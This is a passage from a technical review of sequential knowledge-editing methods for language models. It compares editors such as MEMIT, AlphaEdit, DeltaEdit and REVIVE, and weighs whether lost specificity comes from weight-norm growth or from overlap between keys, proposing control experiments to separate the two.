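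This could become a problem as edits accumulate, because outputs have fewer dimensions than keys (1,600 versus 6,400 in GPT-2 XL). MOSE holds the weight norm fixed, but it also can't change the length of any single key's value.

A constant norm by itself protects nothing. If $R$ is a random orthogonal matrix, it sends each output to an unrelated direction that is almost at right angles to the old one when there are thousands of dimensions. The average squared shift is

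$$\operatorname{average}\|RWk-Wk\|^2=2\|Wk\|^2$$

so a typical output moves by about 1.4 times its own length. The next layer would receive vectors of the usual size with scrambled content.

Xu and colleagues multiplied one of Llama 3's matrices by a series of random orthogonal matrices. They report that the norm and condition number stayed stable, as the proof requires, but they don't report what happened to the model's answers. The multiplication should make facts stored in that matrix unreadable, though the whole model might survive, since an unedited layer can supply as little as 1% of the total output length. Much of MOSE's locality must therefore come from the part of its objective that preserves old outputs, not just from the constant norm.

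### Random noise of equal norm

Another control compares random changes of the same size instead of factual edits. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* did this by adding noise to Llama 3. Noise on the strongest singular directions sharply reduced scores on general language tasks, while noise on the weakest had little effect.

To find where the model's abilities lie, the researchers first rebuilt the weight matrices from only the strongest directions, using just enough to make up 5% of the sum of the singular values. The rebuilt model kept about 63% of its original performance on four language tasks. This finding and the noise experiment led them to build REVIVE, an editor that keeps updates away from the strongest directions.

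In the noise experiment, the noise matrix for a group $G$ of input directions $v_j$ is

$$\Delta=\varepsilon\,\frac{N}{\|N\|},\qquad N=\sum_{j\in G}\sum_i\alpha_{ij}\,u_iv_j^\top$$

The $\alpha_{ij}$ are random numbers from a normal distribution, the $u_i$ are output directions, and $\varepsilon$ sets the norm, which is the same for every group.

Equal norms don't mean equal changes in output. If $G$ contains $m$ directions and $k_G$ is the part of a key that lies along them, the average squared shift in that key's output is approximately

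$$\frac{\varepsilon^2\|k_G\|^2}{m}$$

Ordinary keys may be larger along each of the strongest directions. An experimenter could test this by holding the norm equal in whitened coordinates, so that every group of directions moves ordinary outputs by the same average distance.

The paper's appendix reports similar trends when the noise is limited to a group of output directions. If the design mirrors the first experiment's, this version is more revealing, because the noise acts on all input directions alike, so the average squared shift for a given key is the same for every group. Noise along the strongest output directions still did more harm. Neither the norm of a weight change nor the average distance it moves the outputs would then be enough to predict the damage, because the direction of the shift also matters.

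Real edits, which write chosen values for chosen keys, may reach the strongest directions more or less often than this noise does.

### Changing only the scale

A simpler control would test whether a large norm does harm on its own by multiplying the edited layer's original matrix by a constant $c > 1$, without making any edits. This increases only the norm and the layer's share of the residual stream. Every output of the matrix keeps its direction, and there is no new answer to leak to other subjects.

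The constant could be chosen to match either the norm or the layer's share of the total output length after a real run of edits, and the two choices can give very different constants. In Llama 3, multiplying layer 8's matrix by 10, roughly the norm growth under MEMIT, would raise the layer's share from 1% to only about 9% if the other layers' outputs kept their lengths. Matching the share of almost 40% that followed the MEMIT run would require a factor of about 66.

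After 10,000 AlphaEdit edits, the norm of the edited matrices in Llama 3 had only doubled, but the model's performance had declined. To test whether size alone is responsible, an experimenter can double the same matrices in an unedited copy. If the copy still performs normally, size alone can't explain the decline. If multiplying the matrices by ten makes an unedited model produce nonsense, norm growth can cause general collapse without any overlapping edits. Uniform scaling wouldn't reproduce every effect of a long run of edits, because edits enlarge the matrices unevenly, mostly along the keys they change.

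None of the editing studies described so far reports this control. The closest is a training experiment in *Learnable Multipliers* (2026), which varied the scale of a model's MLP matrices relative to its other parts by changing the learning rate and the strength of weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights). This made performance worse. When each MLP matrix also had a single trainable multiplier, the multipliers compensated for the change in scale, the outputs kept a constant size, and the loss of performance disappeared.

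This suggests that the harm comes from the size of a layer's output relative to that of other layers, not from the matrix norm itself. However, the experiment changed all the MLPs and let the model adapt during training. Suddenly changing a few layers of a trained model could do more harm or less.

*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) rescales only the activations of a few critical neurons in finished models. In two 70-billion-parameter models, setting these activations to zero raised perplexity more than any other scaling factor in the comparison. Removing a few neurons is very different from enlarging a whole matrix, so the result has little bearing on norm growth.

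### Specificity loss without norm growth

The rescaled run on Llama 3 suggests that specificity can fall sharply without runaway norm growth. Key overlap is the obvious candidate for the remaining loss, but over-optimized values could also contribute. Rescaling changes the length of a new value but doesn't shorten the search that finds it, so the value's direction may still favor the new answer more strongly than the edit needs.

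Gupta and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much this matters. On GPT-2 XL, early stopping raised specificity after 10,000 edits by about 4 points for MEMIT, AlphaEdit and EMMET. The unedited model scores about 78, and the three editors scored between 52 and 58 without early stopping, so early stopping recovered about a sixth to a fifth of the loss. Part of that gain may come from shorter values, since a search that ends sooner has less time to lengthen them. The paper's norm plots don't show early stopping on its own.

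The ENCORE run on Llama 3 supports the same conclusion. Each layer's share of the output stayed close to its original level, but specificity was about 30 points below the unedited model's. Most of this loss seems to come from something other than over-optimized values and norm growth, unless early stopping removes only part of the over-optimization.

A comparison of two editors that limit norm growth also suggests that key overlap may cause some spillover. After 10,000 edits to Llama 3, Liu and colleagues measured a specificity of 57 for ENCORE and 65 for AlphaEdit with rescaling. Only AlphaEdit steers its updates away from existing keys, but the editors differ in other ways too, including how many facts they edit at once, so the eight-point difference is weak evidence.

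Key overlap can cause spillover even when it is weaker than the overlap between closely related names. By the earlier estimate, which assumes residuals in independent directions, 20,877 ROME-style edits to Llama 3 would move the output for a typical unrelated key by about 1.2 residual lengths. AlphaEdit's projection should reduce this shift, but keeping the weight norm bounded doesn't prevent it.

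The effects of limiting norm growth and limiting interference are also hard to separate when an editor does both. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) describes StableEdit, an editor whose updates have bounded norms and are nearly orthogonal to one another. The paper credits the orthogonality with reducing forgetting and the bounded norms with preventing collapse, but both properties depend on the same normalization step. Without that step, successive updates were no longer close to orthogonal. Their norms also became so small that the model barely learned the edits, so a small norm can simply reflect a failure to edit.

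A better test would combine rescaling with early stopping and check whether the neighbors that fail are the ones with the largest overlaps. Liu and colleagues came close to this test when they added rescaling to ENCORE on WikiBigEdit. After 32,541 edits, the model answered 45.9% of the locality questions correctly, but their results table has no score for the unedited model, and they did not measure overlaps.

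## Edits made with orthogonalized or less overlapping keys

Editors that limit norm growth still lose much of their specificity. The complementary experiment is to reduce key overlap and see how much of the loss disappears. Several editing methods make updates that their designers call orthogonal, but the methods differ in what they make orthogonal, so they may not all provide this test.

For a single edit at one layer, the update is a column vector times a row vector:

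$$\Delta=r\,b^\top$$

Here $r$ is the edit residual, $b$ is a vector that the editor computes from the edited key, and $b\cdot k_j$ is the overlap with another key $k_j$. An editor can lower this overlap by computing a $b$ that has smaller dot products with the keys of existing knowledge. An experimenter can also lower it by picking facts whose keys overlap little. Making the residuals of successive edits orthogonal doesn't change any overlap, but it stops the edits from pushing an output in the same direction.

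| Method | Part of the update it changes | What it keeps the update away from |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | $b$ | Keys of a sample of existing facts |
| O-Edit | $r$ | Residuals of earlier edits, and directions important for ordinary text |
| DeltaEdit | $r$, with $b$ taken from AlphaEdit | Residuals of earlier edits |
| AdaEdit | Both | Nothing in particular, but it makes the update sparse |
| REVIVE | Both | The strongest singular directions of the matrix |

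### Shielding the original keys

Fang and colleagues build AlphaEdit's projection in four steps:

1. Collect the keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the columns of a matrix $K_0$.
2. Compute $K_0K_0^\top$ and find its eigenvectors. Each eigenvalue measures how far the sampled keys extend along that direction.
3. Keep only the eigenvectors with eigenvalues below 0.01, as the columns of $\hat U$, and form $P=\hat U\hat U^\top$. Multiplying a key by $P$ deletes everything outside these directions.
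4. Find the update $\Delta P$ that minimizes

$$\|(W+\Delta P)K_1-V_1\|^2+\|\Delta P\|^2+\|\Delta PK_p\|^2$$

The first term writes the new values $V_1$ for the edited keys $K_1$. The second penalizes large updates, and the third penalizes changes to the outputs for $K_p$, the keys of earlier edits.

If the sampled keys had no component in the remaining directions, $PK_0$ would be zero and no update could change their outputs. These directions would then form the null space that Fang and colleagues' proof assumes. An exact null space is unlikely in practice, because a Llama 3 key has 14,336 entries and 100,000 different keys will normally span all 14,336 dimensions. Only the zero vector is then orthogonal to all of them, so a $P$ that kept only exact null directions would block every edit. The cutoff of 0.01 allows edits by keeping directions in which the sampled keys have only small components.

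The algebra also shows which keys the projection fails to protect. For the first edit in a run, the formula for the update reduces to

$$\Delta P\,k_j=\frac{k_e^\top Pk_j}{1+k_e^\top Pk_e}\;r$$

so spillover depends only on the parts of the two keys that survive the projection. Suppose keys have three entries and the projection deletes the first one. The edited key is (5, 1, 0), and two other keys are (5, 0.8, 0.6) and (5, 0, 1). All three look alike before the projection, with cosines above 0.95. Afterwards they are (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1) in the remaining two directions. The edit moves its own output by 0.5 residuals, the second key's by 0.4 and the third key's by nothing.

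The projection thus removes directions that most keys share and keeps those that distinguish a few of them. Closely related subjects may well share these rarer directions, which would explain why Llama 3's specificity fell by more than 20 points in 2,000 edits despite the projection. Earlier edits are protected even less, because the third term is only a penalty. Since AlphaEdit changes five layers of Llama 3, edits to lower layers can also change the keys that reach higher ones.

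Fang and colleagues ran a useful test of the shield by computing $K_0$ from smaller samples and repeating the 2,000 edits:

| Share of the sample used | Llama 3 efficacy | Llama 3 specificity | GPT-J specificity | GPT-2 XL specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98.9 | 67.9 | 75.5 | 66.4 |
| 50% | 97.9 | 63.5 | 70.9 | 61.8 |
| 10% | 95.2 | 56.1 | 68.0 | 58.1 |

When the sample was cut to a tenth, Llama 3 lost almost 12 points of specificity, although the editor and the number of edits stayed the same and efficacy barely changed. The remaining 10,000 keys can't span Llama 3's 14,336 dimensions, so they have an exact null space. Using it protects the sampled keys perfectly but protects the neighbors in the test less well than the full sample did.

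The size of individual updates doesn't easily explain this result. To write a full residual, an update needs a norm of at least $\|r\|/\|Pk_e\|$. A smaller sample leaves more directions under the cutoff, which makes $Pk_e$ longer and the necessary update smaller, yet specificity still fell. The residuals might have grown faster over the run, but the results don't include the weight norms needed to check this.

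Comparisons between editors also favor shielding, though less clearly. After 2,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT and AlphaEdit had similar efficacy (98.6 and 99.8), but AlphaEdit had higher specificity (75.5, compared with 63.6 for MEMIT and 83.1 for the unedited model). RECT, which makes each update sparse but doesn't project keys, had a specificity of 72.2 and an efficacy of 98.8. Its edits carried over to rephrased prompts 87% of the time, compared with 96% for AlphaEdit, and this weaker generalization may explain some of RECT's specificity.

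### Making edits orthogonal to one another

Cai and Cao (2024), in *O-Edit*, made an early attempt to keep successive edits from interfering with each other. They tried to make each update orthogonal to earlier updates and to the model's "implicit knowledge", which they estimated by summing the gradients on Wikipedia text without training the model.

O-Edit takes the strongest output directions of all earlier updates combined and adds a penalty to the search for a new value, so that the new update has a low cosine similarity with them. It does the same for the gradient directions. Where these conflict with an earlier edit, the edit takes priority, since the Wikipedia gradients may favor the very fact that the edit replaced. A variant called O-Edit+ lets the search run freely and then subtracts the overlapping part from the finished update. If the columns of $U$ are the directions to avoid,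 the result is

$$(I-UU^\top)\,r\,b^\top$$

The vector $b$ hasn't changed, so neither has any key overlap. O-Edit+ also removes part of the residual, so what it writes differs slightly from what the search found.

Cai and Cao report an average 4.2-fold improvement over existing methods on Mistral and Llama 3. The ratio is this high partly because the older methods did badly. On Mistral, ROME's average score fell from 0.52 after 200 edits to 0.21 after 500.

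The same two researchers returned to the problem with Cao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing*. Their measure of interference, superimposed noise, compares the total change in the output for an edited key with the change that its own edit made:

$$\text{noise}_e=\Big\|\sum_i (b_i\cdot k_e)\,r_i\Big\|^2-\big\|(b_e\cdot k_e)\,r_e\big\|^2$$

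Expanding the square gives terms that each multiply two overlaps by the dot product of two residuals, $r_i\cdot r_j$. Noise is therefore high when many edits overlap with the same key and push its output in similar directions. In runs on GPT-2 XL and Llama 3, edit success declined as the average noise rose and dropped sharply once the noise passed a certain level.

That link can't separate overlap from norm growth. If every residual doubles in length while the overlaps stay the same, the noise quadruples. The measure also covers only edited facts, so it provides little evidence about unedited ones.

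Cao and colleagues also found that the average overlap between edits on GPT-2 XL was much lower with AlphaEdit than with MEMIT, but AlphaEdit's success still declined over the run. They concluded that shielding keys was not enough and built DeltaEdit, which keeps AlphaEdit's $b$ and constrains the residual. Before each edit, DeltaEdit measures the squared distance that earlier edits have moved the output for the new key. If that distance is unusually large compared with a running average, DeltaEdit projects the residual after every step of the search to keep it orthogonal to what earlier edits wrote.

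The output dimension limits how many residuals can be orthogonal to one another. It is 1,600 in GPT-2 XL and 4,096 in Llama 3. DeltaEdit blocks at most three quarters of these dimensions, which is 1,200 in GPT-2 XL and 3,072 in Llama 3. If each edit adds a new direction, a run of 3,000 edits reaches this cap after 1,200 edits in GPT-2 XL and ends just short of it in Llama 3.

Since DeltaEdit and AlphaEdit compute $b$ in the same way, comparing them amounts to an ablation of the residual constraint. Cao and colleagues made 3,000 CounterFact edits and counted an answer only if it was the model's top choice:

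| | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, AlphaEdit | 77.1 | 53.9 | 17.6 |
| Llama 3, DeltaEdit | 93.9 | 56.5 | 34.2 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 85.9 | 46.2 | 53.2 |
| GPT-2 XL, DeltaEdit | 93.8 | 54.4 | 53.3 |

More edits survived in both models, but specificity improved only on Llama 3. The two methods were nearly equal on ZsRE. Cao and colleagues suggest that answers in ZsRE are less alike, so the residuals conflict less in the first place.

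DeltaEdit also raised Llama 3's specificity score from 64.4 to 78.7 on a test that compares the probabilities of two answers. This score is hard to trust, because a MEMIT model whose top choice was wrong for every edit scored 81.6, higher than DeltaEdit, while a similarly broken PRUNE model scored 17.1.

The residual constraint evidently helps edits survive, but it is less clear why. Confining the search may change both the length and the direction of the residuals, and the paper reports neither residual lengths nor weight norms.

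In *AdaEdit*, Li and Chu (2025) use a different measure of interference, the absolute cosine similarity between each pair of target vectors that MEMIT would write. They computed it for 500 facts in Llama 2. The vectors were less similar when they were found using only the MLP's output than when using attention's output or the layer's full state. Li and Chu conclude that MLP-only targets are less entangled. But these targets were also much shorter than the attention-based ones, so both length and direction differ in the comparison.

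AdaEdit's other component makes each update sparse. It splits the update into singular directions, keeps the strongest ones, and sets all but the largest entries of each singular vector to zero. Then it rescales the vectors to their original length and rebuilds the update. For a single fact, the resulting update changes only a few output entries and depends on only a few entries of the key. Two edits that depend on different entries of a key are less likely to interfere.

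Because the vectors regain their length, this step doesn't change the norm of a one-fact update. In a run of 500 edits to Llama 2, it preserved MEMIT's performance better than dropping 80% of the update's entries. If interference were the cause, we would expect a benefit at equal update norm. However, nobody measured how the sparse updates changed the overlaps, and equal norms at each step don't guarantee that later residuals stay equally long.

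After 3,000 single CounterFact edits to Llama 3, AdaEdit had an efficacy of 97.3 and a specificity of 68.2. AlphaEdit scored 97.2 and 68.5 in one of the paper's tables and 96.4 and 67.5 in another, apparently for the same test, so the two methods are practically tied. The unedited model's specificity was 88.7. AdaEdit doesn't use a null-space projection, so shielding existing keys isn't the only way to keep this much specificity. Li and Chu tested the MLP-only targets and the sparsifying step separately on 500 edits, but they don't report results for the full method with either one removed.

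### Facts that share a subject

Key overlap can be varied without changing the editing method by choosing which facts to edit. Facts about the same subject are useful for this because their keys are almost identical. Besides the small batches described earlier, *MEMIT-Merge* compares batches of 100 facts that are either all about John Smith or each about a different subject.

| MEMIT, 100 edits | Efficacy, same subject | Efficacy, different subjects | Specificity, same subject | Specificity, different subjects |
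|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 38 | 99 | 98 | 82 |
| GPT-J | 27 | 100 | 100 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 31 | 99 | 100 | 91 |

The high-overlap batches did less damage to unrelated facts, but the paper attributes this to most of the edits failing and so barely changing the model. The result may therefore not be evidence against key overlap as a cause of spillover.

The algebra suggests that a batch of edits with a shared key changes the weights much less than a batch with orthogonal keys. A matrix can return only one output for one key, so when 100 facts share a key, the best compromise is roughly the average of their 100 residuals. If the residuals have equal length and independent directions, the average is a tenth as long as one residual. With 100 orthogonal keys, the matrix can store every residual separately, and the total update has a norm 100 times that of the shared-key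 update, even though both batches contain 100 edits.

The merged method in the same paper gives a fairer comparison. It groups the facts about a subject and searches for one value that makes all their prompts produce the right answers. The keys overlap as much as before, but they are no longer assigned conflicting values. On Llama 3, efficacy rose from 38 to 71 while specificity stayed at 98. Ordinary fine-tuning, which doesn't use keys and values, had an efficacy of 67 with one subject and 73 with many. So the failures came largely from assigning different values to the same key. That conflict hardly arises when one edit spills over onto a fact that nobody is editing.

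A further experiment varied key similarity by degrees, using batches of prompts for a small Qwen2.5 model with an average distance between keys of 0, 10 or 25. Edits succeeded less often when the keys were closer. This graded comparison is a better test than an all-or-nothing one, but the distances are between raw keys, and whitening can change their overlap completely. The batches also use different sentence templates, which could affect success regardless of key distance.

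All these results concern overlap between edits. To study spillover onto existing knowledge, an experimenter would have to choose which facts to edit by how much their keys overlap with those of a fixed set of unedited test facts. The edited facts' keys could then overlap little with each other but a lot with the test facts' keys, or the reverse.

### Why separating edits also slows norm growth

A method that reduces interference usually reduces norm growth too, so its success doesn't reveal which change helped. Part of the reason is simple geometry. The squared norm of a sum of updates is

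$$\Big\|\sum_i\Delta_i\Big\|^2=\sum_i\|\Delta_i\|^2+2\sum_{i<j}\langle\Delta_i,\Delta_j\rangle$$

The sum of 10,000 updates of norm 1 has a norm of 100 if the updates are all orthogonal and 10,000 if they all point the same way. Reducing overlap among either the keys or the residuals makes the sum of aligned updates smaller. Reducing overlap among the keys also weakens norm feedback.

AlphaEdit also explicitly penalizes large updates, which adds to these effects. When Gupta and colleagues made 10,000 edits to Llama 3, the weight norm only doubled with AlphaEdit but grew more than tenfold with MEMIT. AlphaEdit's advantage in shorter runs therefore may not come from the projection alone.

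By the end of these longer runs, the advantage in specificity had gone:

| Specificity after 10,000 edits | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 51.3 | 52.9 |
| Llama 2 | 61.0 | 53.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 57.9 | 56.0 |

On Llama 3, both scores are too close to chance to reveal any difference. On Llama 2, AlphaEdit did worse than MEMIT, and its efficacy was also lower (61 versus 81). Shielding a fixed sample of keys evidently doesn't protect neighboring facts indefinitely.

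This protection doesn't prevent problems from very large target values either. When Fang and colleagues tried two other sets of facts on Llama 3, some examples had abnormally large hidden states and very large target values. Making these edits could have destabilized the model, so they filtered the examples out.

Li and Chu measured an even larger contrast in one layer of Llama 2, where 1,000 MEMIT edits raised the norm from 117 to 9,291. PMET, a related method that optimizes the outputs of attention and the MLP separately, changed the same norm by only 1%. But a stable norm may also mean that the edits wrote little into the weights. In *MEMIT-Merge*'s test with 100 different subjects, PMET's efficacy was 46 on Llama 3 and 25 on GPT-J, while MEMIT's was at least 99 on both.

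### Filtering out the strongest directions

REVIVE, the editor from *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, combines both effects in one operation. It takes the update from any other editor and expresses it in the singular directions of the weight matrix:

$$\Delta=\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\,u_iv_j^\top$$

Here $v_j$ is an input direction and $u_i$ is an output direction, both ordered from strongest to weakest. REVIVE finds the smallest $k$ for which the top $k$ singular values make up 10% of the total. It then sets $\alpha_{ij}$ to zero wherever $i$ or $j$ is at most $k$, and applies the remaining terms.

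Removing the strongest input directions should reduce overlap with ordinary keys, if those keys lie mostly along them. Removing the strongest output directions limits what the edit can write. Because the squared norm of the update is the sum of the $\alpha_{ij}^2$, deleting any of these terms also makes the update smaller. A single filter therefore changes the overlaps, the residual and the norm.

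The effect on the norm was dramatic. This is the Frobenius norm of one GPT-J matrix during a run of CounterFact edits:

| Edits | MEMIT | MEMIT with REVIVE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 106 | 106 |
| 2,000 | 5,590 | 154 |
| 4,000 | 8,650 | 156 |
| 6,000 | 13,012 | 159 |
| 8,000 | 13,872 | 161 |
| 10,000 | 20,947 | 163 |

With the filter, most of the norm growth came in the first 2,000 edits. Without it, the norm rose almost 200-fold, but the sum of the absolute values of all entries rose less than sixfold, so a tiny share of the entries must have become enormous. The damage to a given key would then depend heavily on whether the key activates those entries, so even this extreme case of norm growth may involve key overlap.

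Specificity recovered much less than the norm did. These are the scores after 10,000 edits in batches of 100:

| | Efficacy | Specificity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, unedited | 7.0 | 89.7 | 635 |
| MEMIT | 62.3 | 48.1 | 522 |
| MEMIT with REVIVE | 95.6 | 62.2 | 603 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 15.2 | 83.5 | 622 |
| MEMIT | 54.0 | 53.6 | 594 |
| MEMIT with REVIVE | 97.6 | 66.5 | 616 |

GPT-J is the more informative case because the paper also gives its weight norm. The norm grew by only 55% and the text remained fluent, but the model lost 17 points of specificity, about half its original margin over chance. If the other edited layers grew about as much as the one in the table, large norm growth can't have caused that loss. Key overlap that remains after the filter is a plausible cause, but the experiment doesn't measure it.

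On Llama 3, five different editors had specificity scores between 55 and 66 when combined with REVIVE. One of them, NSE, had scored 86 without REVIVE and fell to 66 with it. Much of the original specificity probably came from edits that had failed, since NSE without REVIVE had an efficacy of only 78 and its edits carried over to rephrased prompts just 44% of the time. With REVIVE, these scores rose to 99 and 92.

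### What a clean comparison has to hold equal

To isolate the effect of key overlap, an experiment needs the same number of edits in each condition and about the same success rate, including on rephrased prompts. The lengths of the written values and of the residuals should also match across conditions, or the analysis has to correct for the difference.

None of the comparisons in this section controls all of these:

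| Comparison | Number of edits | Efficacy | Length of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit with 100% or 10% of the key sample, Llama 3 | Equal | 99 and 95 | Not controlled |
| AlphaEdit and DeltaEdit, Llama 3 | Equal | 77 and 94 | Not controlled |
| Different subjects and same subject, Llama 3 | Equal | 99 and 38 | Not controlled |
| MEMIT without and with REVIVE, GPT-J | Equal | 54 and 98 | Not controlled |

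The AlphaEdit test comes closest to separating the effect of key overlap from that of weight-norm growth. Repeating it with every new value rescaled to a fixed length, and recording the residual lengths, would show whether the 12-point difference in specificity remains.

Projection methods also need a control for the projection itself, because removing any part of an update makes it smaller and limits what it can write. A researcher could remove random directions that account for the same share of the update's squared norm. If REVIVE or AlphaEdit still preserved more specificity than this control at equal efficacy, the benefit would have to come from the particular directions they protect.

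## Damage as a function of the number of edits

Key overlap and weight-norm growth should make damage grow at different rates as the number of edits increases, so an experiment that controls neither can still provide some evidence for telling them apart.

### The curve each cause implies

If every edit has an overlap of 0.02 with an unedited key and a residual of length 5, each edit moves that key's output by 0.1. The output's distance from its original value grows like the square root of the number of edits if the residuals point in independent random directions, and linearly if they all point the same way. With norm feedback, each edit instead increases the size of the matrix and of the values by some percentage.

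| | After $n$ edits | 100 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, random directions | $0.1\sqrt n$ | 1 | 10 |
| Overlap, aligned residuals | $0.1\,n$ | 10 | 1,000 |
| Norm feedback, 0.1% per edit | $1.001^n$ | 1.1 | about 22,000 |

The last row gives a multiple of the starting size and the other two give distances, so the rows can be compared only by the growth along each one.

Real residuals probably fall between random and aligned. If the average cosine between two residuals is $c$, and the overlaps are all equal, the squared shift is

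$$p^2\|r\|^2\,\big[\,n+n(n-1)\,c\,\big]$$

With $c=0.01$, the shift grows as the square root of the number of edits for roughly the first hundred edits, then linearly. After 10,000 edits it is about 100, ten times the shift in the random case. So even a slight shared direction matters over many edits, unless positive and negative overlaps cancel out.

A simple check is to double the number of edits, which multiplies the damage by 1.4 if the directions are random and by 2 if they are aligned. Under feedback, the factor keeps rising as edits accumulate. If each edit increases the weight norm by 0.1%, the total increase is 2.1 times as large after 200 edits as after 100, but about 150 times as large after 10,000 as after 5,000. In the first few hundred edits, feedback therefore looks almost exactly like aligned overlap.

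Feedback should also make later edits cause more of the damage. If aligned residuals grow by 0.1% per edit, the last 1,000 of 10,000 edits cause 63% of the shift, compared with 10% if the residuals stay constant. An experimenter could test for this by checking whether wrong answers about other subjects come mostly from recent edits.

### The exponential result and its assumptions

Liu and colleagues derive exponential growth in their Proposition 3.2. They start from their lemma on how much one edit adds to the squared norm, and add three approximations based on measurements:

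- The edited keys have roughly constant length, so $1/\|k\|^2$ is close to a constant $K$.
- The average squared length of the new values rises in a straight line with the squared weight norm, with slope $s_{\text{new}}$ and intercept $b_{\text{new}}$.
- The old values follow a similar line, with a smaller slope $s_{\text{old}}$ and intercept $b_{\text{old}}$.

If $X_n$ is the expected squared norm after $n$ edits, these approximations give

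$$X_n\approx R\,X_{n-1}+(R-1)\,a,\qquad R=1+K(s_{\text{new}}-s_{\text{old}}),\qquad a=\frac{b_{\text{new}}-b_{\text{old}}}{s_{\text{new}}-s_{\text{old}}}$$

and therefore

$$X_n\approx R^nX_0+a\,(R^n-1)$$

The growth is exponential because $s_{\text{new}}$ exceeds $s_{\text{old}}$, which makes $R$ greater than 1. Rescaling every new value to a fixed length sets $s_{\text{new}}$ to zero, so $R$ drops below 1 and the norm settles at a limit.

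Liu and colleagues then edited Llama 3 and GPT-J with MEMIT and plotted the logarithm of the weight norm, relative to its starting value, against the number of edits. Exponential growth should give a straight line on this plot, and straight lines closely fit the data from both models.

The fits are better evidence for the approximations than for the cause. Exponential growth follows once the gap between new and old values widens in proportion to the squared norm. The derivation also predicts a straight line on a logarithmic plot only if $a=0$, because $X_n+a$ is the quantity that grows by a fixed percentage. Over a limited range, a steep power of $n$ can look nearly straight on the same plot, and Liu and colleagues don't report fitting one.

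*More Edits, More Stable* provides some separate evidence for feedback, since AlphaEdit's individual updates became steadily larger as it applied 20,000 edits from the ZsRE test set to Llama 3.

### Upper limits on norm growth

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* gives formulas for the upper bounds on norm growth mentioned earlier. Let $C_r$ be the length of the longest residual and $C_k$ the length of the longest key. Let $\lambda_{\min}$ be the smallest eigenvalue of $K_0K_0^\top$, where $K_0$ holds the ordinary keys, and let $\alpha$ be a lower bound on the mean squared component of the keys along any direction.

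| Editor | Most that $t$ edits can add to the norm | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores earlier edits | $\dfrac{C_r}{2\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}}\,t$ | Every edit can add the same amount |
| Protects earlier keys | $\dfrac{C_rC_k}{\alpha}(1+\ln t)$ | The limit for edit number $s$ shrinks like $1/s$ |
| Batch-equivalent | $\dfrac{C_rC_k}{\alpha}$ | One joint solution covers all the edits |

The paper shows that each kind of growth is possible by reducing the matrix to a single number. Every edit has the same key, 1, and the same residual. If the residual is also 1, then 10,000 edits add 5,000 to the matrix when the editor ignores earlier edits, about 8.8 when it protects them, and just under 1 with the batch-equivalent update. Because all the keys overlap completely and all the residuals are aligned, this example is the worst case for both the norm and overlap.

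The logarithmic and constant limits describe the long run. Their proofs require the edited keys to span the whole key space, but a Llama 3 key has 14,336 entries, so 10,000 edited keys can't span it. For a run of that length, the limits can serve as a guide but aren't guaranteed to hold.

These limits assume bounded residuals, so the linear limit doesn't contradict the exponential fits. If the longest residual grows in proportion to the norm, each edit can increase the norm by a fixed percentage, and the linear limit becomes exponential. The logarithmic limit becomes a power of $t$, because the percentage each edit can add shrinks like $1/s$. Protecting earlier keys should therefore slow feedback considerably, at least once the limit applies.

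Protecting earlier edits delayed collapse but did not prevent it. Editors that ignored earlier edits typically degraded within a few hundred single edits, while those that protected them lasted for thousands. Even with protection, MEMIT's norm rose sharply at around 6,000 edits, just as edit success and accuracy on SST, a film-review sentiment test, fell sharply. Filtering the updates afterwards helped less. Four filters, applied to a version of AlphaEdit that ignores earlier edits, kept it working for only a few hundred more edits.

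### What the batch-equivalent update removes

Batch and sequential editing of the same facts start from the same key overlaps, but the update itself shows why a difference in damage need not come from the norm. If $\Delta_j$ is the total change after $j$ edits, the next edit gives

$$\Delta_{j+1}=\Delta_j+\lambda_1\,(r_{j+1}-\Delta_jk_{j+1})\,k_{j+1}^\top A_{j+1}^{-1}$$

The matrix $A_{j+1}$ combines the ordinary keys with all the edited keys, $\lambda_1$ sets the weight given to the edits, and $r_{j+1}$ is the residual measured in the original model.

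The term $\Delta_jk_{j+1}$ is the interference that earlier edits have caused in the new key's output. Subtracting it in the update repairs the overlap damage to that key and keeps an inflated matrix from enlarging the new value. The same step therefore removes both norm feedback and overlap between edits.

For a single layer, the batch-equivalent editor differs algebraically from a sequential editor that protects earlier keys only in how it sets the target value. Both write a target value and measure the residual against the current matrix. The batch-equivalent editor sets the target by adding a correction to the original model's output, whereas the sequential editor adds its correction to the edited model's output, which includes the effects of earlier edits.

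The paper also tests a version that takes its targets from the edited model, which makes feedback possible again, but still computes the weights jointly, starting from the original ones. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen3-8B, using MEMIT's procedure for several layers, efficacy was 93.8 and locality was 8.3. With targets from the original model, the scores were 89.7 and 9.0, and ordinary batch editing scored 92.1 and 8.5. So targets from an edited model need not cause collapse if the editor computes the weights jointly. The paper gives no weight norms for this test, so feedback may have been present but weak.

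### Ten thousand edits to Qwen3-8B

The main experiment on Qwen3-8B used the batch-equivalent version of MEMIT, one fact at a time, and treated the edited layers independently:

| CounterFact edits | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality | SST accuracy | Layer 4 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 83.0 | 170 |
| 2,000 | 97.6 | 53.1 | 10.8 | 83.0 | 177 |
| 5,000 | 95.7 | 51.6 | 9.9 | 84.0 | 193 |
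| 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 | 81.5 | 212 |

General abilities barely changed. Scores on all four general tasks are multiples of 0.5, as they would be with 200 test questions each, so the drop in SST accuracy may amount to three questions. The weight norm's growth also slowed, from 4% between 1,000 and 2,000 edits to 1.4% over the last 1,000, whereas feedback predicts that it would speed up.

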